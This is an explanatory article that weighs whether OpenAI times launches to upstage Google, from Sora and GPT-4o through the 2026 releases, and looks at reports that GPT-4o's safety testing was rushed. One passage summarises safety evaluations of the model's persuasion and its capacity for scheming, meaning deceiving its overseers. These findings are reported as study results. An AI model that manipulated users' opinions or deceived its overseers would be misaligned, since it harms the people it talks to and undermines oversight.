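# Does OpenAI time its launches to upstage Google?

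## What the claim says, and the day of Sora and Gemini 1.5

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, competes with Google to build the most capable AI models. Since early 2024, reporters and commentators have said that OpenAI times its announcements to take attention away from Google's. They most often cite two cases. In February 2024, OpenAI showed Sora, a model that makes video from written descriptions, on the day Google announced a new version of its Gemini model. In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference.

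The usual word for this is counterprogramming, meaning scheduling one's own event to draw attention from a rival's. It comes from television. People who make the accusation do not all mean the same thing by it, though, and it helps to pull apart three versions:

- Coincidence of dates: two companies' announcements fall on the same or adjacent days, whatever the reason. Sora and Gemini 1.5 both appeared on 15 February 2024.
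- Date choice: a company has an announcement ready and picks the day because of what a rival is doing. OpenAI would have done this if it had a finished Sora demonstration on hand and published it on the 15th because Google had news that day.
- Acceleration: a company brings a launch forward, before the planned work is finished, because of a rival's date. To invent a case: OpenAI plans four weeks of testing and a June launch, learns that Google will announce something in mid-May, and launches in May after one week.

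Date choice and acceleration are both counterprogramming. A coincidence of dates is only the observation that makes people suspect it.

A calendar is enough to show that launch dates coincided. Showing that OpenAI chose a date because of Google's requires evidence of what people at OpenAI knew and why they made the decision, such as an internal message, a former employee's account, or a record of a launch that moved once Google's date became known. A run of clashes longer than chance would produce could also count. Showing that OpenAI accelerated a launch requires all of that evidence, plus the original schedule and a list of what the company left undone. The list matters because a company that launches two weeks early may have skipped safety tests or only minor improvements to its website.

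Launch timing is mainly a safety concern when a company brings a release forward. Holding a finished model for a few days barely changes how well it has been tested. An earlier launch leaves less time for safety evaluation, the testing of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, because this needs a nearly finished model and so tends to come at the end of the schedule. Axios' *OpenAI, Google and Runway race to generate AI video* raised the general worry that fiercer competition makes companies more likely to put release dates ahead of safety, but it gave no instance of this happening.

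How hard the claim is to prove depends a lot on the kind of Google event. Google I/O is the company's annual developer conference, held in May, and Google publishes the dates months ahead. In 2024 Google's chief executive gave the keynote on 14 May (Pichai, 2024, *Google I/O 2024*). A competitor can expect the technology press to be paying attention that week and can book its own event for the day before. An accuser has to show only that the date affected OpenAI's plans, since OpenAI would have known it. When Google releases a model without notice, as in the February clash, there is no date to plan around, so an accuser must first explain how OpenAI could have known about the release or reacted to it within hours.

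### 15 February 2024, by the hour

Google announced Gemini 1.5 before OpenAI announced Sora. Kahn's *Google unveils a more capable Gemini Pro AI* (2024) and SiliconANGLE's *Google announces Gemini 1.5 for developers to experiment on* (2024) are both timestamped 10:00 a.m. Eastern time. Two outlets publishing at the same time, exactly on the hour, suggests that Google had briefed reporters beforehand and barred them from publishing earlier.

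OpenAI announced Sora later the same day. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Sora for video, Gemini 1.5's infinite context*, a newsletter post from the next day, says Google's announcement came "a few hours before Sora", and the commentary *Sora What* also says OpenAI announced it "hours after" Google. The exact time is less clear, but *Fortune* had a full article on Sora up by 4:28 p.m. Eastern. That leaves a window of about six hours, and "a few hours" suggests a time near the middle of it.

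Ordinary office hours would also produce this gap, though it looks like a reply to Google and most people read it that way. Ten in the morning in New York is seven in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so if OpenAI published at a normal time in its own morning, it would have come out a few hours after Google even if it wasn't reacting to Google.

### What each company showed

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a mid-sized model with a context window of up to one million tokens. The context window is the amount of material a model can take in at once, and a token is a chunk of text a little shorter than a word. According to Kahn, a million tokens is about 700,000 words, an hour of video or 11 hours of audio, and the nearest publicly available rival, a Claude model from Anthropic, had a window of 200,000 tokens. Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, showed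 reporters a video in which the model found a scene in a silent Buster Keaton film and explained why a pawn ticket in it mattered to the plot.

Few people could use it. Google (2024) invited developers to sign up for a private preview, and the million-token window was labelled experimental.

On its launch page, OpenAI presented Sora, a model that could generate videos up to a minute long from a written prompt. The company gave access to red teamers, who probe a system for harms before release, and to some visual artists, designers and filmmakers. Everyone else could only watch the clips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then spent much of the day on X asking for captions and posting the videos Sora generated from them. At one point, Analytics India Magazine reported, he said he had to step out and that more videos would follow in about 45 minutes.

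Both companies had announced something that the general public could not use. Nikunj Kothari, a partner at Khosla Ventures, complained that he could not try Gemini 1.5. He could not try Sora either, but Altman was taking requests, and that felt closer to trying it. In remarks quoted in Business Insider's *Sam Altman just reminded everyone why OpenAI is leading the pack* (2024), Kothari predicted that Sora would "vastly overshadow" what he called Google's very impressive achievements.

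### Who got the attention

He seems to have been right about the attention, at least for that week. *Fortune* ran its Gemini story at 10:00. Its afternoon piece on Sora, *OpenAI just shifted the generative AI battle to Hollywood* (Robison, 2024), does not mention Gemini 1.5, and neither does the next morning's piece, *AI just took another huge step* (Hetzner, 2024). Newsletters that covered both launches put Sora at the top and Gemini second.

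Several writers thought Gemini 1.5 deserved more attention than Sora. Interconnects said Gemini 1.5 would arguably change how people use language models far more than Sora would, but that Sora had the captivating visual demo. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Sora* (2024) went further in a digression, calling Gemini 1.5 the most important release of the day, perhaps of the year, while conceding that it "went under the radar".

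Sora also overshadowed Meta, which announced V-JEPA, a model for learning from video, on the same Thursday. Interconnects described that news as "totally buried". None of these writers suggested that OpenAI had timed Sora to bury Meta's news, though Sora probably overshadowed it more than Google's. This suggests that a buried announcement is poor evidence that anyone meant to bury it. People suspected OpenAI of targeting Google because they were already following the rivalry between the two companies.

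### The claim spreads

Within a day, coverage of the clash had turned to OpenAI's behaviour, in wording that ranged from neutral to openly accusing. AI Business' *OpenAI Debuts ‘Insane Quality’ Video Generation Model* noted that OpenAI had shown Sora on the same day as Google's update, without suggesting a motive. Android Authority's *OpenAI's new AI model transforms text into 60 second videos* (2024) implied one with the phrase "Not to be outdone". Analytics India Magazine wrote that Altman "stole the spotlight".

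The newsletters were blunter. In *OpenAI changes the AI video world!*, Cheung (2024) wrote that Google had started strongly but OpenAI "countered with a stealth drop". That newsletter put its readership at over 450,000. Superhuman's *OpenAI announces a new video model*, which went to more than 500,000 readers by the publisher's own count, said that OpenAI "has a habit of one-upping its competitors", especially Google. Superhuman was thus making the general claim three months before GPT-4o, but it listed no earlier examples of the habit.

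The Algorithmic Bridge made the accusation of intent most directly, telling Google that OpenAI "didn't want to give you a single ounce of protagonism".

The verb "countered" is weak evidence that OpenAI timed Sora to upstage Google. That same morning, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen Sora, Kahn had written that Google was "countering" OpenAI, which had announced a memory feature for ChatGPT earlier in the week. Journalists covering two rivals that both release products constantly will describe nearly any launch as an answer to the last one, whichever company went second.

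### What evidence there is of intent

The sources consulted contain no statement from anyone at OpenAI or Google about why Sora came out on that day, though one may exist elsewhere. OpenAI said it was showing Sora before it was a product to share its research progress early, and that it wanted feedback from creative professionals. These reasons account for a preview some time in early 2024 but don't explain why it chose the 15th. Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI’s New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora* reported that the company declined to answer most of the magazine's questions.

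The remaining evidence is circumstantial, and the main weakness in the accusation is that Google had not published a date for Gemini 1.5. Outsiders had little reason to expect it. Google had widely released its previous top model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, only the week before, at $20 a month, and was now announcing a smaller model of about the same quality. The commentary *The One and a Half Gemini* called that sequence "truly bizarre". OpenAI could have aimed at the date only if one of two things were true.

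Someone may have told OpenAI in advance. Vinyals had briefed reporters before the announcement, so people outside Google knew it was coming. One of them, or someone at Google, could have passed the news on. But there is no evidence that anyone did, and a possible leak is weak grounds for an accusation.

Alternatively, OpenAI may have had the demonstration ready and published it once Google's news was out. That would not have required a leak, only a finished web page and a decision that morning. A rumour reported at the time fits this explanation. The Algorithmic Bridge repeated a claim by Jimmy Apples, a pseudonymous leaker, that OpenAI had had Sora ready since March, eleven months earlier, and said this would explain the company's knack for disrupting competitors' publicity. It would if true, but the article included the caveat "if Jimmy Apples is to be believed", and nobody appears to have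 confirmed the claim.

OpenAI released its technical report on Sora after the videos. AI Business described the report as coming soon, and Interconnects says it appeared later in the day. The delay is weak evidence that OpenAI was rushing to answer Google, because a company might also hold back a finished paper to get two rounds of coverage in one day.

OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to Gemini to want good news that week. Hetzner presented Sora as the company's comeback after November 2023, when its board fired Altman and then took him back, and noted that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known member of the founding team, had left again days before the launch. Google had shown its own video model, Lumiere, in January. Wanting to answer Lumiere would be competing with Google, but it would not explain why OpenAI chose the 15th.

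The accusers' best point is how easily OpenAI could have moved the date. A public release requires enough computing power to serve the users, prices, customer support and finished safety testing, while a demonstration needs only a page, some clips and someone to post them. Robison called the Sora clips a "limited, hand-picked exhibit", and if OpenAI had them ready, it could have posted them on the Thursday as easily as on the following Tuesday. This shows only that OpenAI could have timed the announcement to upstage Google. The case that it did so is thin, and coincidence remains a plausible explanation.

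OpenAI only demonstrated Sora that day, which also counts heavily against acceleration. Red teamers got access on the day of the announcement, so the demonstration could not have cut short that round of outside testing. Axios reported that ChatGPT's paying subscribers got Sora in December 2024, about ten months later. Even if someone at OpenAI did pick 15 February to upstage Google, there is no sign that any safety evaluation was lost as a result.

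The pointed safety question in that day's coverage was about Google. Kahn observed that Britain's AI Safety Institute, a new government body meant to test the most powerful models, could not protect the public if companies released models far faster than it could evaluate them. Vinyals said Google was keeping its promises to share safety information with the British and American governments, but he did not say whether the institute had evaluated Gemini 1.5 Pro.

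## GPT-4o and Google I/O 2024: the evidence of intent

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it had known the date of Google I/O for two months, whereas it had no published Google date to target when it showed Sora. People familiar with OpenAI's inner workings later told reporters that the company chose the GPT-4o date based on Google's, and that the schedule left the safety team too little time to test the model.

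The model was GPT-4o, where the "o" stands for "omni". It handles sound and images as well as text. At the launch, OpenAI's staff spoke to it, showed it pictures and had it translate a live conversation.

### From Google's notice to Google's keynote

- 14 March 2024: Banks (2024), in *Tune in for Google I/O on May 14*, announced the conference on Google's behalf, with keynotes starting at 10 a.m. Pacific time.
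- April: A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, saw that the time for testing GPT-4o would be tight and raised it with company leaders. He described these talks to the Washington Post, whose report the Sun Journal also carried.
- 9 May: Tong (2024), in *OpenAI plans to announce Google search competitor on Monday, sources say*, reported for Reuters that OpenAI would present a search product on 13 May, though the date could change.
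- 10 May: Altman denied that a search engine was coming. OpenAI announced a livestream for 13 May at 10 a.m. Pacific, "to demo some ChatGPT and GPT-4 updates", as VentureBeat reported. Shares in Google's parent company recovered some of the day's losses on the news, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Announce ChatGPT Product Updates Via Livestream Monday* (2024).
- 13 May: Google posted a video of a new camera feature shortly before OpenAI's livestream. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, then presented GPT-4o in a demonstration that The Information timed at 26 minutes.
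- 14 May: Google's keynote began at 10 a.m.

OpenAI scheduled its event exactly 24 hours before Google's. It had two months to plan around Google's conference, but Google could not have planned around the livestream, which OpenAI announced publicly only three days ahead. The April talks also indicate that OpenAI already had a launch deadline, since the tester could only have found the time too short if he knew the deadline.

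OpenAI therefore knew the date, and much of that week's press inferred a motive from that. Fortune (2024) noted on launch day only that I/O was starting the next day, but Android Central's *Google showcases a potential answer to GPT-4o ahead of I/O* (2024) stated that the timing "was not by accident" and offered only the adjacent dates as proof. Coverage of the search rumour had already added a motive in the same way. NDTV's *OpenAI May Announce Google Search Competitor On Monday* (2024), which carried the Reuters story, said the announcement "could be timed" a day before I/O. Android Authority's *OpenAI may have a ChatGPT surprise planned just before Google I/O 2024* (2024) turned this into a Reuters report that OpenAI "wants to steal Google's limelight". OpenAI did not launch a search product that Monday.

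### Google's teaser

Google's video that morning showed someone pointing a phone camera at the I/O stage and asking Gemini what was going on. Gemini answered that people seemed to be setting up for a large event. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tried To Steal OpenAI's Thunder* (2024) says Google posted the video about 45 minutes before OpenAI's livestream, while Business Insider's *Looks like Google tried to one-up OpenAI* (2024) says about 30. OpenAI then demonstrated a very similar feature with a livelier voice.

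Google had known the hour of OpenAI's event since Friday and could have timed its trailer around it. But companies often post a trailer the day before a conference, and this one was filmed on the conference stage. Google did not immediately respond to Business Insider's question about it. The evidence that Google meant to upstage OpenAI is therefore about as good as the evidence on Sora, since both consist of suggestive timing and an obvious motive.

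Whatever OpenAI intended, its GPT-4o launch did not overshadow Google I/O as Sora had overshadowed Gemini 1.5. The day after the keynote, Goldman (2024) published an article headlined *Google I/O shows why the search giant is sitting pretty against OpenAI*.

### What insiders told reporters

Three news reports carry most of the case, and they do not all say the same thing.

The Washington Post's report came first, in July 2024. Its criticism relies on three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. They said that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The testers fitted the evaluations into one week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. One of the three told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." The Post also reported that employees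 expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought the first time it mattered.

The Post's reporting is good evidence that OpenAI had a fixed launch date and a short testing period. It does not connect the date with Google and gives no evidence about why OpenAI chose it.

On 27 September 2024, a Wall Street Journal article on tensions inside OpenAI linked the GPT-4o launch to I/O. Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024), a short summary of that article, attributes the complaints about rushed launches and inadequate safety testing to employees, without giving a number.

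*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), published by *Fortune* four days later, gives the most detailed account of motive. According to its sources, OpenAI knew that Google would use I/O to introduce many AI features and tease a model with abilities like GPT-4o's. OpenAI "desperately wanted" to draw attention away from Google's announcements and to stop any story that Google was pulling ahead, so it scheduled its own event for 13 May. Google's conference had "largely dictated" the deadline. If that is right, OpenAI knew some of what Google would announce, as well as when, though the article does not explain how.

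The same article says teams had nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. Safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date could not move.

Kahn and colleagues attribute the nine days, the plea to Murati and her answer to one person, and the description of the launch as "unusually chaotic even by OpenAI standards" to another. They attribute the claim about Google to "the sources", so at least two people made it. They also write that they independently confirmed parts of the Journal's already published timeline with multiple sources.

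"Independently" means that *Fortune* did its own reporting, but the same people could have spoken to both publications, or to the Post. All the critics are anonymous, and probably only a few people had direct knowledge of the testing. The accounts also overlap, since a week and nine days could easily be the same period counted differently. The three reports may therefore repeat the claims of one or two people rather than confirm each other. A cautious reading is that a handful of insiders describe a rush, and at least two of them blame Google's date for it.

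The preparedness team member who told the Post about the April talks was defending the company and, unlike a critic, had reason to play down the rush. He said that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". His account is fairly strong evidence that the testing period was short, but he gave no reason for the launch date.

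Karen Hao's 2025 book on OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, as summarised on Pedro Doria's wiki, gives three reasons for the aggressive schedule: beating Google I/O, answering strong new models from Anthropic, and making up for delays to Orion, OpenAI's next large model. According to the summary, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, imposed the schedule, and an internal memo warned that the company was acting irresponsibly. These details are second-hand and may be unreliable, but mixed motives are to be expected. Anthropic's releases and Orion's delays would explain why OpenAI wanted to launch something that spring, but not why it did so exactly one day before Google's keynote.

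### OpenAI's denial

OpenAI answered these reports twice. In July its spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. She said that OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests, had held back some multimedia features at first so that safety work could continue, and would allow more time in future.

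In October OpenAI denied the claim about Google in Kahn and colleagues, saying that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine its release timelines. It added that it had "followed a deliberate and empirical safety process" and had found GPT-4o safe to deploy.

That second answer is hard to reconcile with what the company's own tester had said in July. In April he and the leaders, including Murati, had agreed on what he called a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the evaluations turned up anything alarming. Bad results would have changed which model OpenAI launched, but apparently not the launch date. If readiness alone had set the timeline, OpenAI could have waited and would not have needed such a plan.

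In OpenAI's defense, keeping a tested version in reserve was a sensible precaution, because it meant that the fixed date did not commit the company to releasing a model that had failed. In the weeks before, the team also did dry runs, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the internal group that reviews the results that it would have little time. But the testers did not control the deadline. The plan could help only with problems that showed up before the launch, and the one finding that people later argued about came afterwards.

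### The persuasion rating

The argument was over a rating under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's public safety report on the model, explains that the company rated models in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, the ability to act autonomously, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model's overall rating is its worst rating in any category. OpenAI may release a model rated "medium", but it must add safeguards that bring a "high" rating down to medium before release. A single "high" for persuasion would therefore have been enough to hold up GPT-4o.

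OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of GPT-4o's text "medium". The company had compared political articles and chatbot conversations generated by the model with articles by professional writers, measuring how far each shifted people's opinions. Overall the model was no more persuasive than the writers, but it beat them in three of twelve comparisons, which put it slightly over the line from low to medium. OpenAI rated the risk from its voice low, after a study of more than 3,800 people in which GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones, and its spoken conversations 65%. The model also rated low in the other three risk categories.

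One of Kahn and colleagues' sources said that the safety team had not completely finished or checked its testing by launch day, and that its preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe. After the launch, a safety researcher found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion and told colleagues that it might really be "high".

OpenAI did not deny that such results existed, but said that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk. It added that hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely.

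Nobody outside the company can judge this from what the two sides have published, because neither described the flaw. GPT-4o scored at the very bottom of medium on the published test, so a true "high" would have been a big jump. That is some reason to doubt the later result, but it could equally be a reason to doubt the first, which a tired team had produced in a hurry. The point about hundreds of millions of users is weaker than it seems, because OpenAI would have no easy way of noticing if a chatbot nudged people's votes or talked some of them into a conspiracy theory.

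Even if OpenAI is right about the flaw, the episode shows the problem with a short testing period. The company was still finding and resolving a contradictory result, on a question that could have blocked the release, after the public already had the model.

### Which tests OpenAI squeezed

More than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, worked on successive versions of GPT-4o from early March until late June 2024. This work began about two months before launch and continued for roughly six weeks afterward, so the widely repeated phrase "one week of safety testing" is wrong if taken literally. Ten people tested an early version in the first phase, and 65 tested near-final versions in the phone app in the last.

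The new voice impressed people most, but the public did not get it in May. The version OpenAI released on 13 May produced only text. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that the company had delayed the voice feature until autumn for more safety tests, which confused users who had expected it immediately. OpenAI handled the voice roughly as it had handled Sora, demonstrating it on the day that suited the company and finishing the testing later.

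OpenAI compressed its Preparedness Framework testing, most of which was on text. The system card says that the company ran these evaluations throughout training, "including a final sweep before model launch". The week reported in the *Post* and the nine days reported in *Fortune* most likely refer to that final sweep. This would reconcile the accounts, since OpenAI could truthfully point to months of testing even if its staff had only a week for the last round. But the sweep matters more than its length suggests, because it tests the model that people will actually use, and earlier versions may lack abilities that the last stages of training bring out.

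Two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, also tested GPT-4o for dangerous abilities, but only after the text version was out, which was too late to inform the launch decision. METR ran it on 86 long tasks and found no significant improvement over GPT-4 in working autonomously. Apollo concluded that it was probably not capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning deceiving its overseers in pursuit of a goal.

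Upstaging Google may not fully explain the rush, because a demonstration alone would have been enough to take attention from I/O. OpenAI could have shown both voice and text on 13 May and released neither for a month, and the headlines would probably have been much the same. Its decision to release the text model immediately put the testers under pressure. Presumably OpenAI thought that a product people could use that day would make a stronger impression than another preview, or it had commercial reasons that had little to do with Google.

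### Date choice or acceleration?

The claim that OpenAI chose 13 May because of Google is well attested, though everyone who makes it is anonymous and the company denies it. At least two people told *Fortune* this, and the Journal had already reported the same link. The known facts are consistent with it. Google's date was public by mid-March, OpenAI was working to a deadline by April, and it scheduled its event for the same hour as Google's, one day before. There is no comparable evidence for Sora.

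Neither the Post nor Kahn and colleagues give an earlier schedule, so they don't show whether OpenAI brought the launch forward. The testers would have lost weeks if OpenAI had moved the launch up from June because of Google's date, but only three days if it had always meant to launch in mid-May and chose the 13th over the 16th.

The reported details fit neither of these accounts as well as a slightly different one, in which OpenAI set a date, the model was ready late, and the leaders would not postpone. The preparedness team member described his colleagues as planning to have "all systems go the moment we have the model", which sounds as if they were waiting for a model that was late. According to *Fortune*, the safety staff asked Murati for a delay of the kind she had granted before, but did not complain that someone had moved the launch up.

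Refusing to postpone a launch is different from moving it up, but testers lose the same days either way. If the date could not move because of Google's conference, then GPT-4o did get less safety testing as a result. How much less depends on how long Murati would otherwise have given the testers, which the reports don't cover.

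## Other clashes, launches by Google, and what chance would produce

GPT-4o alone is not enough to show that OpenAI habitually times its launches to upstage Google. There were several later clashes, but there are no insiders' accounts of how OpenAI picked those dates. The evidence is mostly that the announcements came close together, and two companies that each announce something every few weeks will often clash by chance.

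### The purchase of io

On Wednesday 21 May 2025, the day after Google opened its I/O conference, OpenAI announced that it was buying io, a startup founded by Apple's former design chief, Jony Ive. The $6.5 billion deal was OpenAI's biggest acquisition so far, according to Kopytoff, Kahn and Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI’s hiring of legendary former Apple design boss Jony Ive*. It was the second year running that OpenAI had big news within a day of the I/O keynote.

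The Verge read this as part of a pattern of the companies needling each other, though Ive's startup had reportedly chosen its name earlier. If so, OpenAI did not invent the name for the occasion, and only the date could have been aimed at Google.

The Algorithmic Bridge, the newsletter that had accused OpenAI most directly over Sora, was more doubtful this time. Its article *Google I/O, OpenAI io, and the Battle for a New World* argued that Google had announced so much that week that trying to upstage it would have looked "lame", especially after OpenAI had done the same thing with GPT-4o. It also described the launch video as too elaborate and self-serious for a prank. The tone is teasing, and the author partly retracts the "lame" argument a sentence later ("Ok, maybe they are lame").

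The first argument isn't strong, because GPT-4o did not overshadow I/O 2024 either, yet insiders say OpenAI wanted it to. The video shows that OpenAI had prepared the announcement well in advance, so a last-minute reaction to Google's keynote is unlikely. But OpenAI could still have chosen which day to publish it, as with the Sora clips.

A better reason for doubt is that two companies have to agree on a purchase, and the day they sign may depend on lawyers. Investors also seem to have taken the news as a threat to Apple, whose shares fell more than 2.5% after the announcement. It seems plausible either that OpenAI chose the date to upstage Google or that the timing was a coincidence. The idea that OpenAI sped up a launch hardly applies, because it was announcing a deal and had no model to test.

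### The Mathematical Olympiad

Two months later the companies clashed over the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. On Saturday 19 July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei posted that one of the company's models had reached gold-medal standard. Google DeepMind announced the same score on Monday. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) noted that only Google had officially entered and had its result certified by the IMO.

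Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, complained about the timing in a post quoted in Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). He said DeepMind had waited because the IMO's board had asked all AI labs to hold their results until experts had verified them and the students had been applauded. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so, posting at about 1 a.m. Pacific time. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Creative Collaboration, 2025) reports that an IMO coordinator contradicted him about the ceremony.

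Accounts of the agreed waiting period differ too. The commentary *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* says the companies working with the IMO agreed to wait until the Monday. It also quotes Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI's conduct, who said they had agreed at a meeting on 16 July to wait until 28 July or later. The later date fits better with what the other companies did. Harmonic, which also had results to share, kept to 28 July, and Creative Collaboration reported that Google moved its announcement forward because OpenAI had already posted. OpenAI was not part of the official assessment and may not have known about the agreement.

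In this case, it was Google that reportedly changed its date because of a rival. Google doesn't seem to have cut any work short, since the IMO had certified the result by then.

OpenAI posted at one in the morning on a Saturday, California time, which is an odd hour to seek headlines. In Australia, where the contest took place, it was early evening and, by Brown's account, the ceremony had just finished. OpenAI seems to have posted as soon as it thought it was allowed to. That suggests it wanted to be first, but not that it picked the day because of Google's plans. The commentary's conclusion that OpenAI "largely stole the spotlight" without breaking any agreement seems fair.

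### Google's two conferences in spring 2026

Google Cloud Next, Google's conference for business customers, ran from 22 to 24 April in 2026. Google had published the dates by the previous December, when Kennedy's *Registration is open for Google Cloud Next 2026!* (2025) invited people to sign up. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator, on 21 April, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) announced its new flagship model on 23 April, the second day of the conference.

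This is the most suggestive of the later clashes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That’s Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) described the image model as part of a bid to appeal to professionals, whom Google was also courting in Las Vegas that week. OpenAI also gave the model a livestream, the only one on its list of past livestreams between late October 2025 and early July 2026. But Cloud Next gets much less public attention than I/O, so a company that wanted to spoil one Google event a year would presumably pick I/O.

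OpenAI did little that could upstage I/O 2026. Google gave its keynote on 19 May, the date of Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*. OpenAI held no livestream that week, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no new model around that time. It announced a programme for Singapore on 19 May and an expansion of its work with national education systems on 20 May, according to the *AI weekly briefing* (2026). Neither was likely to draw attention away from a new Gemini model. SoftwareReviews' *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that both companies also announced that week that they were extending their use of SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated content. If anything, OpenAI's announcement gave Google some publicity, since Google invented the technology.

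### Autumn 2026

The two companies then released so many models that they could hardly avoid each other:

- 2 and 3 September: Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on the Wednesday, as Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, reported. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on the Thursday, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*.
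- 29 and 30 September: OpenAI had invited developers to save 29 September for DevDay, its own annual conference. Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon, its long-delayed flagship, on the 30th.
- 26 and 28 October: OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on the Monday, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Google unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon on the Wednesday, as reported by 유 (2026), in *구글은 제미나이·월드 모델, 오픈AI는 GPT-6.1···새 AI 모델 봇물*.
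- 17 and 18 November: OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which appears in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

Google went second in three of the four cases. If adjacent dates revealed a motive, these would show that Google spent the autumn trying to upstage OpenAI. In the September case, Google could even have planned around OpenAI's conference, since OpenAI had published the date in advance.

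But Gemini 4 was months late, and Google probably released it when it could. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that Google's chief executive had said in May that the next major model would come in June, and that this model never came out. The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* reported that the head of DeepMind had also said publicly, before the release, that Gemini 4 was close. Google might still have held Argon for a day or two to follow DevDay, though there is no evidence that it did.

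Mills also noted that OpenAI had recently scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over security problems. OpenAI cancelled a top model just as its main rival was catching up, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it will release whatever it has to upstage Google.

### Launches by Google and Anthropic against their rivals

Google was timing announcements to upstage rivals, or appearing to, before anyone accused OpenAI of it. It announced Bard, its first rival to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Google also released Gemini 2.0 and a new video model, Veo 2, during "12 days of OpenAI", when OpenAI made an announcement every working day from 5 to 20 December 2024. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

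Of these cases, Bard is the closest match to GPT-4o, because Google announced it one day before a rival's big event. The December releases prove very little, because OpenAI made announcements on twelve working days in a row and Google could have avoided a clash only by holding back finished products for more than two weeks. In the February 2026 case, the dates alone give no reason to blame one company rather than the other.

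Clashes probably happen partly because AI companies commonly time launches against each other and partly because they launch so often that some overlap is unavoidable. Both explanations weaken the charge that OpenAI is unusual, but they don't change what insiders said about GPT-4o. People worried about rushed testing would still have reason to worry if the whole industry timed launches against rivals.

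### How often luck produces a clash

A rough calculation shows how many clashes to expect if OpenAI pays no attention to Google's calendar. It needs some assumptions:

- a year has 250 working days
- OpenAI makes 20 launches a year, spread at random over those days
- a launch clashes with I/O if it falls on the day before the keynote, the day itself or the day after

Each launch then has a 3 in 250, or 1.2%, chance of clashing. The chance that all 20 miss is 0.988^20, or about 79%, so in about 21% of years at least one launch falls next to the keynote by luck. The chance of this happening in two particular years in a row is 21% of 21%, or roughly 5%.

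I/O is only one event. If Google makes announcements on 24 days a year, also at random, about 25% of OpenAI's launches will fall within a working day of one of them, which is five clashes a year by chance.

The figure of 20 launches is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as a launch. OpenAI's release notes list about nine new models in the year to August 2026, but they leave out GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so the real number is around twelve. The company holds about nine livestreams a year. Counting all company news, including acquisitions and deals with governments, would give a far higher number, assumed here to be 100.

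| What counts as a launch | Number a year | Chance of a clash with I/O in one year | Chance in two given years running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livestreams | 9 | 10% | 1% |
| New models | 12 | 13% | 2% |
| The starting assumption | 20 | 21% | 5% |
| All company news (assumed) | 100 | 70% | 49% |

The io announcement in 2025 was an acquisition, so a count that includes it must also include other acquisitions and business news. That means using something like the bottom row, where the chance of a clash two years running is about 50%. The 2% or 5% figures would make GPT-4o in 2024 and io in 2025 fairly good evidence of a habit, but they leave out that other news.

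Google's side of the calculation also needs correcting, at least for recent months. Releasebot's copy of Google's developer notes lists new models on 7 of the 28 working days from 27 October to 3 December 2026. Fifteen of the 28 days, or 54%, were within a working day of a new model. Including the unveiling of Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October raises that to 18 days. In a period like this, an OpenAI launch date picked at random would clash with Google more often than not.

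Releasebot's OpenAI list has three model releases between 27 October and 24 November: a biology model on 30 October, an image classifier on 16 November and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Only GPT-6.2 came within a working day of a new Google model, while chance would have produced one or two such clashes. Three releases are far too few to show that OpenAI avoids Google's launch dates, but they certainly don't show that it targets them.

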